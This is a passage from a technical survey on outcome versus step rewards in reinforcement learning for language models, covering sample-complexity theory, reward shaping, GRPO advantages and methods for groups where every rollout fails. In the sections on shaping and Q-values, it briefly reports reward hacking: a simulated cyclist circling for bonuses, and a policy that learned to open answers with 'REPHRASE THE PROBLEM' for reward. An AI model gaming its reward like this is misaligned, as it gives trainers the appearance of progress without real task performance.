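The error in the estimated value of a new policy is then at most on the order of $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/n}$, for n rollouts, a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions and failure probability δ. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between outcome and step supervision probably comes from the algorithms. The polynomial factors may still matter in practice, since the bound on the number of rollouts grows with H³, which is 8,000 for a 20-step task. Jia and colleagues also prove that a policy's advantage function can serve as a step reward.

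### Having informative data and having to find it

The form is easy because many different rollouts pass through the same states. But a language model's state is all the text so far, so once two responses diverge, they never share a state again. Jia and colleagues note that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. In the ten-token example with uniformly random data, both ratios are 10 billion. The theorem still holds, but the exponential factor is now in the coverage term. If a data set contains no successes, every rollout has a total reward of 0, and a regression can fit the data perfectly by giving every step a reward of 0.

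Step labels on a fixed data set of 1,000 uniformly random ten-token responses would reveal only roughly the first three correct tokens. About 100 of the responses begin with the right token, ten with the right two and one with the right three. Learning the rest would take new responses that start with those three tokens. Most of the saving from step rewards in this example therefore comes from using them to decide what to sample next.

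Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu contrast learning from outcomes and learning from steps in terms of computation. In their view, the equivalence theorem concerns the amount of data needed to learn a reward model. Even with a good outcome-reward model, the learner may have to query it about exponentially many responses before finding one that scores well.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that must collect its own data. They replace coverage with coverability, a measure of how well the best possible data distribution could cover every policy under consideration. When coverability is bounded, their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy from outcome rewards in a polynomial number of episodes, close to what is known for step rewards. The algorithm picks the most optimistic combination of value function and reward model that fits the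 data, acts on it, and updates. Fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where it gathers no new information.

For unrestricted token sequences, coverability is itself exponential in $N$, because there are $k^N$ responses and any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of $k^{-N}$ or less.

Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from outcome rewards can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even in problems with only two steps. In their examples, d parameters determine the rewards, and the learner already knows how actions change the state. Existing algorithms that receive step rewards come within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² episodes, but any algorithm that receives only outcome rewards needs a number of episodes exponential in d to come within even 0.1. Adding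 the two step rewards together destroys the structure that made each one easy to learn. The resulting problem is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is zero unless the chosen vector points close to a hidden direction, which almost no vector does in high dimensions.

### What the base model contributes

A formal proof check or a human label may take more time or money than sampling a response, or less. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) therefore count reward queries and sampled responses separately. They measure the base model by the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to the base model's probability for the same response. This ratio is roughly the number of samples needed to get a good response by chance.

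A poor ratio doesn't necessarily increase the number of reward queries. In their model the reward is a weighted sum of known features, up to a constant for each prompt, so a learner can work out the weights by scoring a few varied responses, even if none is good. The ratio does set a minimum on the number of samples, up to a cap that depends on how strongly the objective penalises drift from the base model. Their proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among many. Even a learner that knows roughly what this response looks like must either search an exponentially large space of parameters or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears.

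Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to both limits. It samples many responses but uses rewards for only those whose features differ enough from those of responses already scored. They also prove, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, that changing the training objective to encourage exploration cannot by itself achieve both kinds of efficiency.

If the learner can restart from any partial response, the number of samples it needs can depend on the ratio for single tokens instead of whole responses. The token ratio can be 2 when the ratio for a response of H tokens is $2^H$. This result complicates the case for step rewards, because it needs rewards for complete responses only. The algorithm assumes that the optimal policy is itself a linear model at the level of tokens, so the value of a partial response can be predicted from known features. The learner can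 therefore learn about good responses from mediocre ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume only that the correct token scores highest and that every wrong response gets 0, which gives the learner much less to extrapolate from.

Even when successes do turn up, it may be hard to tell which early steps led to them. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models a process in which every later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one by a factor η. The information that the outcome carries about a step therefore decays exponentially with the number of steps after it. In simplified form, n samples can reveal the effect of a step at most

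$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\log(n\Delta^2)}{\log(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end, where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 samples, this is about 47 steps. Ten times as many samples would add only about 14. Emadi places this setting outside the equivalence theorem of Jia and colleagues, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps.

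### Mixtures of easy and hard problems

Training with outcome rewards can overcome the barrier if the model can learn the skill that harder problems need from easier ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove this for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each prompt lists L operations, which the model must apply to a starting state in the order listed. The model can already carry out any single operation, so it only has to learn which one comes next. The reward is 1 if the final state is right.

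Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of the correct next state exceeds that of an unrelated one. For much of training, the success rate above chance is about $\Delta^L$, and the gradient is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

If Δ is 0.7, this expression is about 210 times larger for a five-step problem than for a 20-step problem. Training on five-step problems raises Δ. Once it reaches 0.95, the expression for 20 steps has grown about 75-fold and is nearly half as large as the one for five. (In the full model Δ is somewhat lower on longer problems, because more operations compete for the model's attention.)

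When training uses only long problems, the initial gradient is exponentially small in L. When it mixes problems of different lengths, progress depends on the gaps between difficulty levels. If each level is longer than the last by a moderate constant factor, the next level starts to improve while the current one still provides a gradient. If the jumps are much larger, the success rate on the next level stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly, as also happens in the paper's GRPO runs on multi-digit multiplication. Training reaches the longest problems in polynomial time in both cases, but the plateaus are far longer with large jumps.

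Huang and colleagues also prove that supervised training on the correct next state at every step escapes the flat region without easier problems. This supports intermediate feedback in general, but it is weaker evidence for step rewards, because the supervised learner is shown the correct step, while a rewarded learner has to sample it first.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies another task that rewards only the final answer. The model is given the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains that point. Outcome rewards lead to reasoning here "only with the right data", according to the paper's full title.

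Both results assume that hard problems are longer versions of easy ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may need rare skills that easy problems never require, and that their analysis does not cover planning or search.

### What the proofs assume away

Assuming that only one response is correct overstates how many samples outcome rewards require. Real problems have many acceptable solutions, each with many possible wordings, so finding one takes an average of 1/p samples, where p is the total probability of all acceptable responses, and this is far fewer than $k^N$.

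The same assumption, that only one token is correct at each position, also overstates the benefit of step rewards, because it makes every correct step progress. In mathematics, a step can be correct without leading towards the answer. Suppose that five of the ten options at each step are logically sound but only one leads to the answer. A checker that accepts every sound step reduces the search from 10 billion responses to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. That is about a thousand times fewer, but still far more than the 100 guesses needed when only the right option is accepted at each step. Reaching 100 requires a step reward that measures progress as well as correctness.

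Occasional random errors in the checker matter less for the search itself. In the ten-token example, if the checker never rejects a correct token but accepts a wrong one 5% of the time, the first token it accepts at each position is right about 69% of the time. About one in 41 responses built this way is entirely correct. Finding a correct response takes fewer than 10,000 step checks on average, and the outcome reward identifies it. Training a policy on the checker's scores is riskier, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

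Even perfect step rewards can define the wrong goal if the trainer adds them up. Emadi gives the example of a 100-step process with 99% accuracy per step, which gets 99 steps right on average but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time.

The linear models of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu and of Foster and colleagues hold the network's internal features fixed. In a real model, training on one problem can change how the network represents another, so progress may spread further than in the synthetic run, or training may undo earlier gains. The proofs also take the step reward as given. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate one with a reasonable amount of data and computation.

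## Which step scores carry information when every sample fails

The easiest way to get step scores is to sample continuations from the policy itself, because this requires no human labels or stronger model. But the scores then depend entirely on how often the policy succeeds.

### The value of a partial solution

Let $V_h$ be the probability that the policy reaches a correct final answer when it continues from the text after step h. Before the first step, $V_0$ is the base success rate p. After the last step, $V_H$ is the outcome reward R, which is 0 or 1. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure progress, meaning the change in this probability. That change is the step's advantage:

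$$A_h=V_h-V_{h-1}.$$

A step that raises the chance of success from 40% to 60% has an advantage of +0.2, even if the rollout later fails. When the advantages of a whole rollout are added up, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h=V_H-V_0=R-p.$$

The step advantages sum to the outcome reward minus a constant, so they only divide that total among the steps. Suppose the value goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 over a failed four-step rollout. An outcome reward with a baseline of 0.5 gives every step −0.5. The advantages, which are the changes in value at each step, are +0.1, −0.5, 0 and −0.1. They sum to −0.5, and most of the penalty falls on the second step.

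The division leaves the average update unchanged, because the outcome averaged over all continuations of a step is exactly the value after that step. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a policy's own advantages, used as step rewards, lead to the same policy gradient as the outcome reward alone. What changes is the noise. The advantages of different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome:

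$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Var}(A_h)=p(1-p).$$

If a sample succeeds with probability p, an outcome reward gives the weight on every step a variance of p(1−p). With exact advantages, the variances of the step weights add up to p(1−p), so if 20 steps mattered equally, each weight would have a twentieth of that variance.

### Potential-based shaping

The cancelling sum is a case of an older result about extra rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. Their method assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and rewards each move from s to s′ with

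$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here γ is a discount factor on future rewards. If γ is 1 and the potential is 0 once the task has ended, the extra rewards along any rollout add up to minus the potential of the starting state. This sum is the same for every rollout on a prompt, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

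In lecture slides of the same title, Klassen (2016) illustrates the danger with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal makes a forward move worth +2 and a backward move −1. Moving forward and then back therefore gains 1 point, and repeating this enough times earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each forward move, each backward move loses an extra 3 points. Moving forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for heading towards the goal but not punished for heading away, rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

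Using the value V as the potential and adding the shaping reward to the outcome reward gives step advantages. They are therefore safe in the sense of Ng and colleagues, but that does not imply faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner that stores a value estimate for each action makes the same updates whether it receives shaping rewards or starts with the potential added to its estimates. Shaping therefore helps such a learner only as much as the knowledge in the potential does.

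Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value function of the best possible policy. In the 20-step problem where the policy gets each step right 70% of the time, if no later step can repair an error, the ideal potential is 1 until the first error and 0 after it. A wrong first step therefore lowers the potential by 1. If the potential is instead the policy's own value function, the same mistake lowers it by only 0.0008, because the policy was almost certain to fail anyway.

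### Why Q-values can mislead

The continuations can come from a policy other than the one in training. Setlur and colleagues call the policy that generates them the prover, μ. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any prover are a valid step reward. The average total of μ's advantages along π's rollouts is J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's average outcome reward. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximises this total also maximises the average outcome reward.

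The result tolerates some error. If a learned step reward has a mean squared error of ε against the true advantages, the policy that maximises it is worse than the best policy by at most $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where C is a coverage ratio that can be exponentially large for language. A valid step reward may also add no information to the outcome reward. For example, the advantages of a prover that never succeeds are a valid step reward, but they are identical to the outcome reward because they are 0 at every step except the last, where the outcome reward appears.

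The Q-value of a step is the success rate after the step, not the change in success rate. Setlur and colleagues note that earlier PRMs with automatic labels predict this quantity. Jia and colleagues show that maximising the sum of Q-values can give the wrong policy. In their example, the first step leads to situation b or c. The second step then earns 1 or 0 at b, and 2/3 or 1/2 at c. The prover, whose success rates define the Q-values, takes the worse option at both. The largest sum of Q-values is therefore 1 through b and 7/6 through c, so the policy that maximises the sum goes to c and earns 2/3, when it could have earned 1 at b.

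| Route, with the better second step | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Maximising the sum of Q-values means choosing c, which loses 1/3. The sum includes the prover's expected reward of 1/2 on arrival at c, and then the full reward for the second step.

In longer rollouts, this double counting favours needless steps. Suppose a prover solves a problem 90% of the time, and restating the question leaves that rate unchanged. The Q-values of a correct two-step solution, 0.95 and 1, sum to 1.95, while those of ten restatements followed by a wrong answer sum to 9. If advantages are summed instead, each restatement adds 0, so the correct solution totals +0.1 and the wrong one −0.9, however many restatements come first.

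Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they added a prover's Q-values to the reward. Their policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and did not recover, because this empty step received a positive reward. They also say that Q-values and advantages would be equivalent in an idealised update that scores every possible step at every point, since the two differ only by an amount that depends on the preceding text. That holds only if a step's score affects the weight of that step alone. If the trainer sums scores along the rollout, as in the counterexample, the difference changes what the policy is trained to maximise. The step-level variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also sums scores over later steps, although it subtracts their mean first.

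### Estimating values when successes are rare

The exact values are unknown in practice, so the trainer has to estimate them from continuations. In the 20-step example, the success rate after k correct steps is $0.7^{20-k}$:

| Correct steps so far | Rollouts that get this far | Continuations that succeed | Chance of a success among eight continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
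| 1 | 70% | 0.11% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 17% | 77% |

A correct first step raises the success rate of continuations from 0.08% to 0.11%, and a wrong one lowers it to 0. With eight continuations from each, both estimated success rates will almost always be 0. After a correct first step, one success takes nearly 900 continuations on average. After 15 correct steps, eight continuations usually include a success, but only about one rollout in 210 gets that far.

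Cutting rollouts at a different place does not avoid the problem, because a prefix and a continuation that are both sampled from the policy make an ordinary rollout. Continuations therefore succeed at the average rate p wherever the cut falls. At the midpoint of the 20-step problem, one rollout in 35 is still correct, and one in 35 continuations from those correct prefixes succeeds. Finding a first success therefore takes roughly 35 × 35 ≈ 1,250 continuations, each half as long as a full rollout.

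By the same reasoning, if the success rate on any task is p, at most a share p/v of rollouts ever reach a point from which continuations succeed at rate v or better. With p = 0.0008, at most 0.8% of rollouts ever reach a point from which one continuation in ten succeeds. The limit held in trials on a graph-search task. Continuations become useful once the trainer has found a promising prefix, because it can then score the remaining steps with little compute.

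Even exact values would give the early steps very little weight. In the 20-step example, the last five steps account for 83% of the variance in the outcome and the first ten for less than 3%. Setlur and colleagues also observe that a poor policy's advantages are close to zero on most steps.

One of their remedies is to use a best-of-K version of the policy as the prover, which samples K continuations and keeps a correct one if any is correct. Its success rate is $1-(1-V)^K$, or about KV when V is small, so the differences between steps grow about K-fold and their variance about K²-fold. For the 20-step policy with K = 4, a correct first step would lead to success 0.46% of the time instead of 0.11%. But each trial of this prover takes four samples, so the larger scores are no easier to estimate when successes are this rare.

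### The step scores already inside GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but it still compares steps when several rollouts begin the same way. Suppose three of eight rollouts open with the same sentence. Two of those three are correct, and the other six rollouts are wrong. With two successes in eight, correct rollouts again have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. The shared sentence gets the advantages of all three rollouts that contain it, which average +0.96.

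A step-level method would give the same number if it scored the sentence by the success rate of the rollouts that contain it, which is 2/3, then subtracted the group mean of 0.25 and divided by the standard deviation of 0.43. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove the general result that GRPO with outcome rewards has the same objective as a step-level method that scores each shared piece of text by the mean outcome of the rollouts sharing it. After a rollout separates from all the others, the rest of its text is scored by its own outcome.

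The proof groups rollouts that are identical up to and including a given token. The model gives that token the same probability in each of them, so their contributions to the update at that token differ only in the advantage. Replacing each advantage with the average over these rollouts therefore leaves the sum unchanged. The argument requires that the loss weights all tokens in the group equally, without dividing by the length of each response. It also assumes one update per batch, so that GRPO's clipping has no effect.

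Sullivan and Koller checked how often rollouts overlap while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts had partial overlap, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. This criterion is easy to meet, because a group passes if just two of its rollouts share a first token that the others lack. A more informative result is that the shared portion of the text grew sharply as the validation reward levelled off. The hidden step scores therefore carried the most information when the model had already converged on similar solutions.

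They also found that GRPO counts a shared opening once for every rollout that contains it. If most of those rollouts fail, GRPO can discourage the opening of the best one. Their correction divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it.

None of this helps when every sample in a group fails. Every shared piece then has a mean outcome of 0, which equals the group mean, so every hidden step advantage is 0. Deliberately branching rollouts from common prefixes would also give advantages of 0 if every branch failed. All-fail groups can be common even at moderate difficulty. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that nearly 45% of groups of 16 were all-fail early in one training run, and about 35% were at the end.

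Step scores based on the content of successful rollouts carry no information when every rollout fails. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, trained agents that answer questions through repeated searches. They scored each search by the share of its documents that also appeared in correct rollouts on the same question, and reduced the penalty on high-scoring searches in failed rollouts. Human annotators judged 89 of 100 searches with the top score to be helpful. But when all five rollouts in a group failed, there were no reference documents, so every search scored 0. This happened in 25–30% of groups for most of training, and more often at the start.

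### What outside information adds

An externally informed score can distinguish right steps from wrong ones even when every rollout fails. In the 20-step example, a checker that recognises a correct first step will find both right and wrong first steps in 94% of groups of eight rollouts. If six are right and two are wrong, GRPO's normalisation gives the right ones a weight of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. These weights are as large as those from outcome rewards on an easy problem.

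How much information a checker provides about later steps depends on how it scores steps that follow an error. If it scores every step independently, each of the 20 steps has both right and wrong versions in 94% of groups. If it marks everything after the first error as wrong, as in Kim and Yun's work with Lean, only rollouts that are still correct when they reach a step provide new information about it. Among those rollouts, a group contains both right and wrong versions of step 5 about 33% of the time, and of step 10 less than 2% of the time. The policy would then improve mainly on the early steps at first, and as it did, more rollouts would reach the later steps without an error.

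The success rate rises slowly at first as the steps improve. Getting the first step right every time raises it only from 0.08% to 0.11%. Raising the accuracy of every step from 70% to 90% brings it to 12%, and about 65% of groups of eight samples then contain a success. From that point, outcome rewards can provide much of the training signal.

Setlur and colleagues state a theorem that gives a minimum gain from a single update, which grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's possible steps. The proof in their appendix has a reversed sign, and the bound cannot hold for a policy that never completes the later steps, because improving its first step leaves its success rate at 0. Their broader advice, which does not depend on the theorem, is that a prover should distinguish between the steps the policy actually takes, without ranking them very differently from how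 the policy's own values rank them.

A stronger prover is not always more informative, because a very capable one may solve the problem from any starting point, for example by noticing the mistake and starting again. Its success rate then hardly changes from step to step. Setlur and colleagues showed this on a toy task in which the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols. Only provers of intermediate strength helped, because the advantages of the weakest and strongest were close to zero on most steps. The ideal potential also hardly changes from step to step on tasks where every error can be repaired.

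### What outside information costs

An external judge adds computation to every training step. When Wu and colleagues replaced their document scores with judgments from the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, each training step took 1,351 seconds instead of 809, and the run needed 24 GPUs instead of 8. Average accuracy was practically the same, at 56.74 compared with 56.70.

This comparison is little evidence of a judge's value in all-fail groups. The method multiplies each negative GRPO advantage by a factor that depends on the step score, which changes nothing in these groups because their advantages are all 0. To use them, the trainer has to add the outside score to the reward or the advantage.

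Outside scores also contain errors, which tend to be more frequent on hard problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares step-scoring models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 68.2 out of 100 on grade-school problems but 44.3 on the hardest competition set. A model trained on labels from sampled continuations scored 62.5 and 7.7 on the same two sets. Part of that gap reflects the difference between a step's chance of leading to a correct answer and whether the step itself is correct.

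The paper's own method achieved its best result, 85.2 on average and 80.0 on the hardest set, with a four-billion-parameter model. Training rewarded only correct verdicts on whole solutions and used no step labels. The model's scores can still carry outside information, because it reads each step and applies mathematical knowledge from its earlier training. It may therefore detect an error in a failed rollout even if the policy has never solved the problem. A score trained on outcome labels is outcome-derived only if it has no other source of knowledge about the steps.

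Comparing failures with each other can also reward wrong answers. *CoRPO* (2025) examines what happens when a judge gives partial credit and GRPO subtracts the group mean. If most rollouts score −1 and one scores −0.5, that one gets a positive advantage even though its answer is wrong. This is common early in training and on difficult tasks. The paper argues that a failed rollout should never receive a positive signal.

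That rule makes sense for whole rollouts, because a positive advantage would reinforce the mistake that caused the failure along with every other step. But applying it to each step would also rule out rewarding the correct first steps in an all-fail group, which is the main contribution an outside score can make there. Step-level advantages can reinforce those steps and still discourage the error that follows. How useful they are depends on whether the score can tell correct steps from errors on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

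## Experiments that repair the starved update without step scores

A trainer can respond to starved groups using only outcome rewards, by sampling larger groups, discarding groups that carry no signal and sampling again, skipping prompts that look useless, or changing the weight of failures. Step scores are therefore worth the extra work only if they beat these repairs, not just plain GRPO with small groups.

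### How common signal-free groups are

Groups with uniform rewards carry no signal, and they are often the majority in published training runs. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four while training Qwen3.5-9B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. About 69% carried no signal, with 55% all-fail and 14% all-correct. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found uniform rewards in 59% of 16,882 logged training steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late.

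*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of roughly 30% to 99% across two runs. In the larger run, Qwen3-8B-Base initially solved about 2% of the problems in each batch, and each update used 32 problems. If 2% of groups are mixed, more than half of updates of that size contain no mixed group.

A rising share of uniform groups during training often reflects success. In the smaller run of Le and colleagues, the uniform groups that accumulated late were increasingly all-correct, and step scores add little on problems the policy has mastered. The relevant figure here is the share of groups in which every rollout fails, which many papers do not report separately. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 16 rollouts per problem, GRPO left 34% of problems without a success for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 24% for a 7-billion-parameter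 model.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 MATH problems that a small model got either always right or always wrong in 512 rollouts. It found that the penalty for drifting from the original model dominated the update on these problems.

### A large gain on an easy benchmark

Nie and colleagues report the largest improvement after replacing GRPO's standard advantages with 2r − 1, the fixed +1 or −1 described earlier, and training for 200 steps.

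| GSM8K accuracy | Untrained | Standard advantages | 2r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of four, full test set | 25.5% | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| Groups of eight, full test set | 25.5% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| One checkpoint per method, 200 problems, up to 512 tokens | 81.4% | 85.3% | 93.2% |

The results for groups of four are averages over seven random seeds. The worst 2r − 1 run (64.6%) scored far higher than the best standard run (30.6%), so the difference is not due to luck. But 25.5% is strangely low for this model on grade-school problems, and the last row of the table suggests why.

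The full test accepted an answer only if it followed a marker of four hash signs, and the model always chose its most probable token. In the 200-problem test, the untrained model sampled its tokens at random, which usually lowers accuracy if anything, yet it got 81.4% right. It could evidently solve most of the problems. Training had capped responses at 256 tokens with groups of four and at 192 with groups of eight, so the untrained model most likely failed on the full test because it ran out of tokens or left out the marker. Nie and colleagues do not report how many answers failed for these reasons.

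Much of the 45-point gap between the two methods then reflects how quickly each taught the model to finish in the required form. With 512 tokens, the gap is about eight points. The untrained model also solved 97% of the 200 problems at least once in 100 tries, so few of them were out of reach. Failure to finish in the required form probably also explains at least part of the 55% all-fail rate, so that rate is a poor measure of how often a policy fails because the mathematics is too hard.

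Penalising every answer in an all-fail group is also unusually likely to help when the failures are format failures. If most wrong answers are too long, lowering their probability pushes the policy towards shorter answers, which are more likely to earn the reward. Wrong answers to a hard problem may not share a fault that can be corrected this way.

Other results are consistent with this reading. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, Nie and colleagues' models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3% with 2r − 1 and 32.3% with standard advantages over three seeds. Le and colleagues used advantages of ±1 only in uniform groups and kept GRPO for mixed groups. Their average accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. Wang and colleagues used groups of 16, gave successes a fixed weight and scaled the failures to balance them. Their method gives zero advantages in all-fail groups, and it scored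 2.4 points higher than GRPO on average.

### Larger groups and adaptive allocation

With standard advantages, going from four rollouts per group to eight raised accuracy by 53 points, a larger gain than 2r − 1 gave at group size four. Doubling the group size can at most double the share of mixed groups, here from 31% to 62%, so the size of the jump needs further explanation. The runs with larger groups also accumulated gradients over eight passes instead of four and had the tighter length cap. Learning the answer format may also accelerate, because each improvement produces more mixed groups.

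Zhang and colleagues give a more ordinary picture of what group size buys. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different numbers of rollouts per problem and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Rollouts per problem | Minutes per training step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 16.2% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 28.2% |
| 4 | 16.3 | 31.3% |
| 8 | 23.7 | 32.1% |
| 16 | 34.3 | 34.0% |

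Eight times as many rollouts bought about six points. A fixed group size spends as much on a problem that the policy always solves as on one that it almost never solves, and Zhang and colleagues designed a method called AERO to move rollouts between them. With an average budget of 16 rollouts per problem, it works as follows:

1. Sample eight rollouts for every problem.
2. If none succeeds, sample two more at a time until one does or the shared budget runs out.
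3. If fewer than half succeed, keep all the correct rollouts and an equal number of wrong ones.
4. If the group is still uniform, keep about four rollouts and replace the group mean with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of successes in n rollouts.

When all eight rollouts fail, the last rule sets the baseline at 0.1 instead of 0, so each failure gets a small negative advantage. This is a milder version of the penalty in 2r − 1. When Zhang and colleagues added only this rule to GRPO, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 32.2%.

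The full method cut the all-fail share from 34% to 26% on the smaller model and from 24% to 18% on the larger one. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 34.5% on the smaller model, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and from 46.9% to 48.0% on the larger one. The time per training step fell by almost half because the update uses fewer than five rollouts per problem on average. Generating the rollouts takes as long as before.

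These modest gains are a reason for caution in interpreting a strong correlation from the same paper. Zhang and colleagues tracked a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO through training and, at each checkpoint, divided each version's test score by the higher of the two. This relative score had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of problems on which every rollout failed.

A correlation like this would appear even if all-fail groups did no harm, because a better policy fails every attempt on fewer problems. Successive checkpoints of two runs are also far from independent, so the reported p < 0.001 overstates the significance. AERO is a better test because it changes the all-fail share directly. Removing about a quarter of the all-fail problems changed accuracy by about one point or less.

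### Discarding and skipping empty groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, introduced dynamic sampling. The trainer generates complete groups for a set of prompts, throws away the uniform ones, and draws more prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. If a share D of groups is uniform, this takes 1/(1 − D) times as many rollouts, which is five times as many at 80% and 50 times at 98%.

Discarding uniform groups recovers no training signal from them. Such a group adds zero to the summed gradient, so removing it changes only the number of groups the trainer divides by, apart from any drift penalty. Dynamic sampling therefore amounts to GRPO on a larger batch with a larger step. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes such methods as redirecting rollout compute without fundamentally changing the update.

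Le and colleagues compared several repairs on Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that started at about 2%. They ran each filtering method twice, once with a limited number of rollouts and once with as many updates as GRPO:

| Method | Rollouts relative to GRPO | Updates | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, limited rollouts | 1.5 | 32 | 35.1% |
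| Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 5.3 | 1,056 | 49.6% |
| GRESO, limited rollouts | 1.5 | 32 | 35.9% |
| GRESO, equal updates | 4.0 | 1,056 | 49.0% |
| RL-ZVP | 1.0 | 1,056 | 55.1% |

The runs with limited rollouts did badly because filling one batch took about 50 times the usual number of rollouts, so they completed only two batches, or 32 updates. If both dynamic-sampling runs began the same way, those two batches account for 29% of the rollouts in the longer run, which completed 66 batches. Filtering therefore needs the most rollouts per batch at the start of training, when successes are rarest.

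Dynamic sampling did no better than GRPO here, even with five times the rollouts. On a smaller model, it gained 1.8 points with about 2.5 times the rollouts. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that dynamic sampling consistently outperformed GRPO, so the benefit appears to depend on the model and data.

Zheng and colleagues also designed GRESO, which tries to avoid generating useless groups in the first place. They noticed that more than 90% of the prompts that gave no signal in one pass through the data had also given none in an earlier pass. GRESO therefore counts how many times in a row a prompt has just produced a uniform group. After z such visits it skips the prompt with probability

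$$1-p_e^{\,z},$$

where $p_e$ is a base exploration rate. With $p_e$ = 0.5, a prompt with three uniform groups in a row gets sampled one time in eight. Some chance of a return visit is important, since about 20% of prompts that had once been uniform later became useful. GRESO keeps separate exploration rates for prompts that are too easy and too hard, and adjusts them so that about 8% of sampled groups are all-correct and 17% all-fail.

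On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRESO reached 57.5% accuracy with 6.3 million rollouts, while dynamic sampling reached 57.8% with 13.1 million. Training took 88 hours with GRESO and 178 with dynamic sampling. Late in training, only about 20% of prompts gave a signal under ordinary sampling, compared with more than 70% of the prompts GRESO selected.

This saving depends on having a history of past visits to the same prompts. In the limited-rollout runs of Le and colleagues, GRESO used 815,000 rollouts, almost as many as the 827,000 used by dynamic sampling, presumably because it had seen almost none of the prompts before. Two other methods do not need this history. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates a prompt's difficulty before sampling and keeps prompts with intermediate predicted success rates. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group partway through when it seems likely to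 end with uniform rewards. All of these methods reduce training compute by using less of it on prompts that the policy cannot solve.

### Drawing an update from uniform groups

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) distinguishes filtering and skipping from methods that revive uniform groups, and RL-ZVP, the method of Le and colleagues, is of the reviving kind. It leaves mixed groups to GRPO. In a uniform group, it gives each token an advantage based on its entropy $H_t$, which measures how uncertain the policy was about which token to write:

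$$\hat A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if every rollout is correct,}\\[2pt] -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_k-H_t\big) & \text{if every rollout is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

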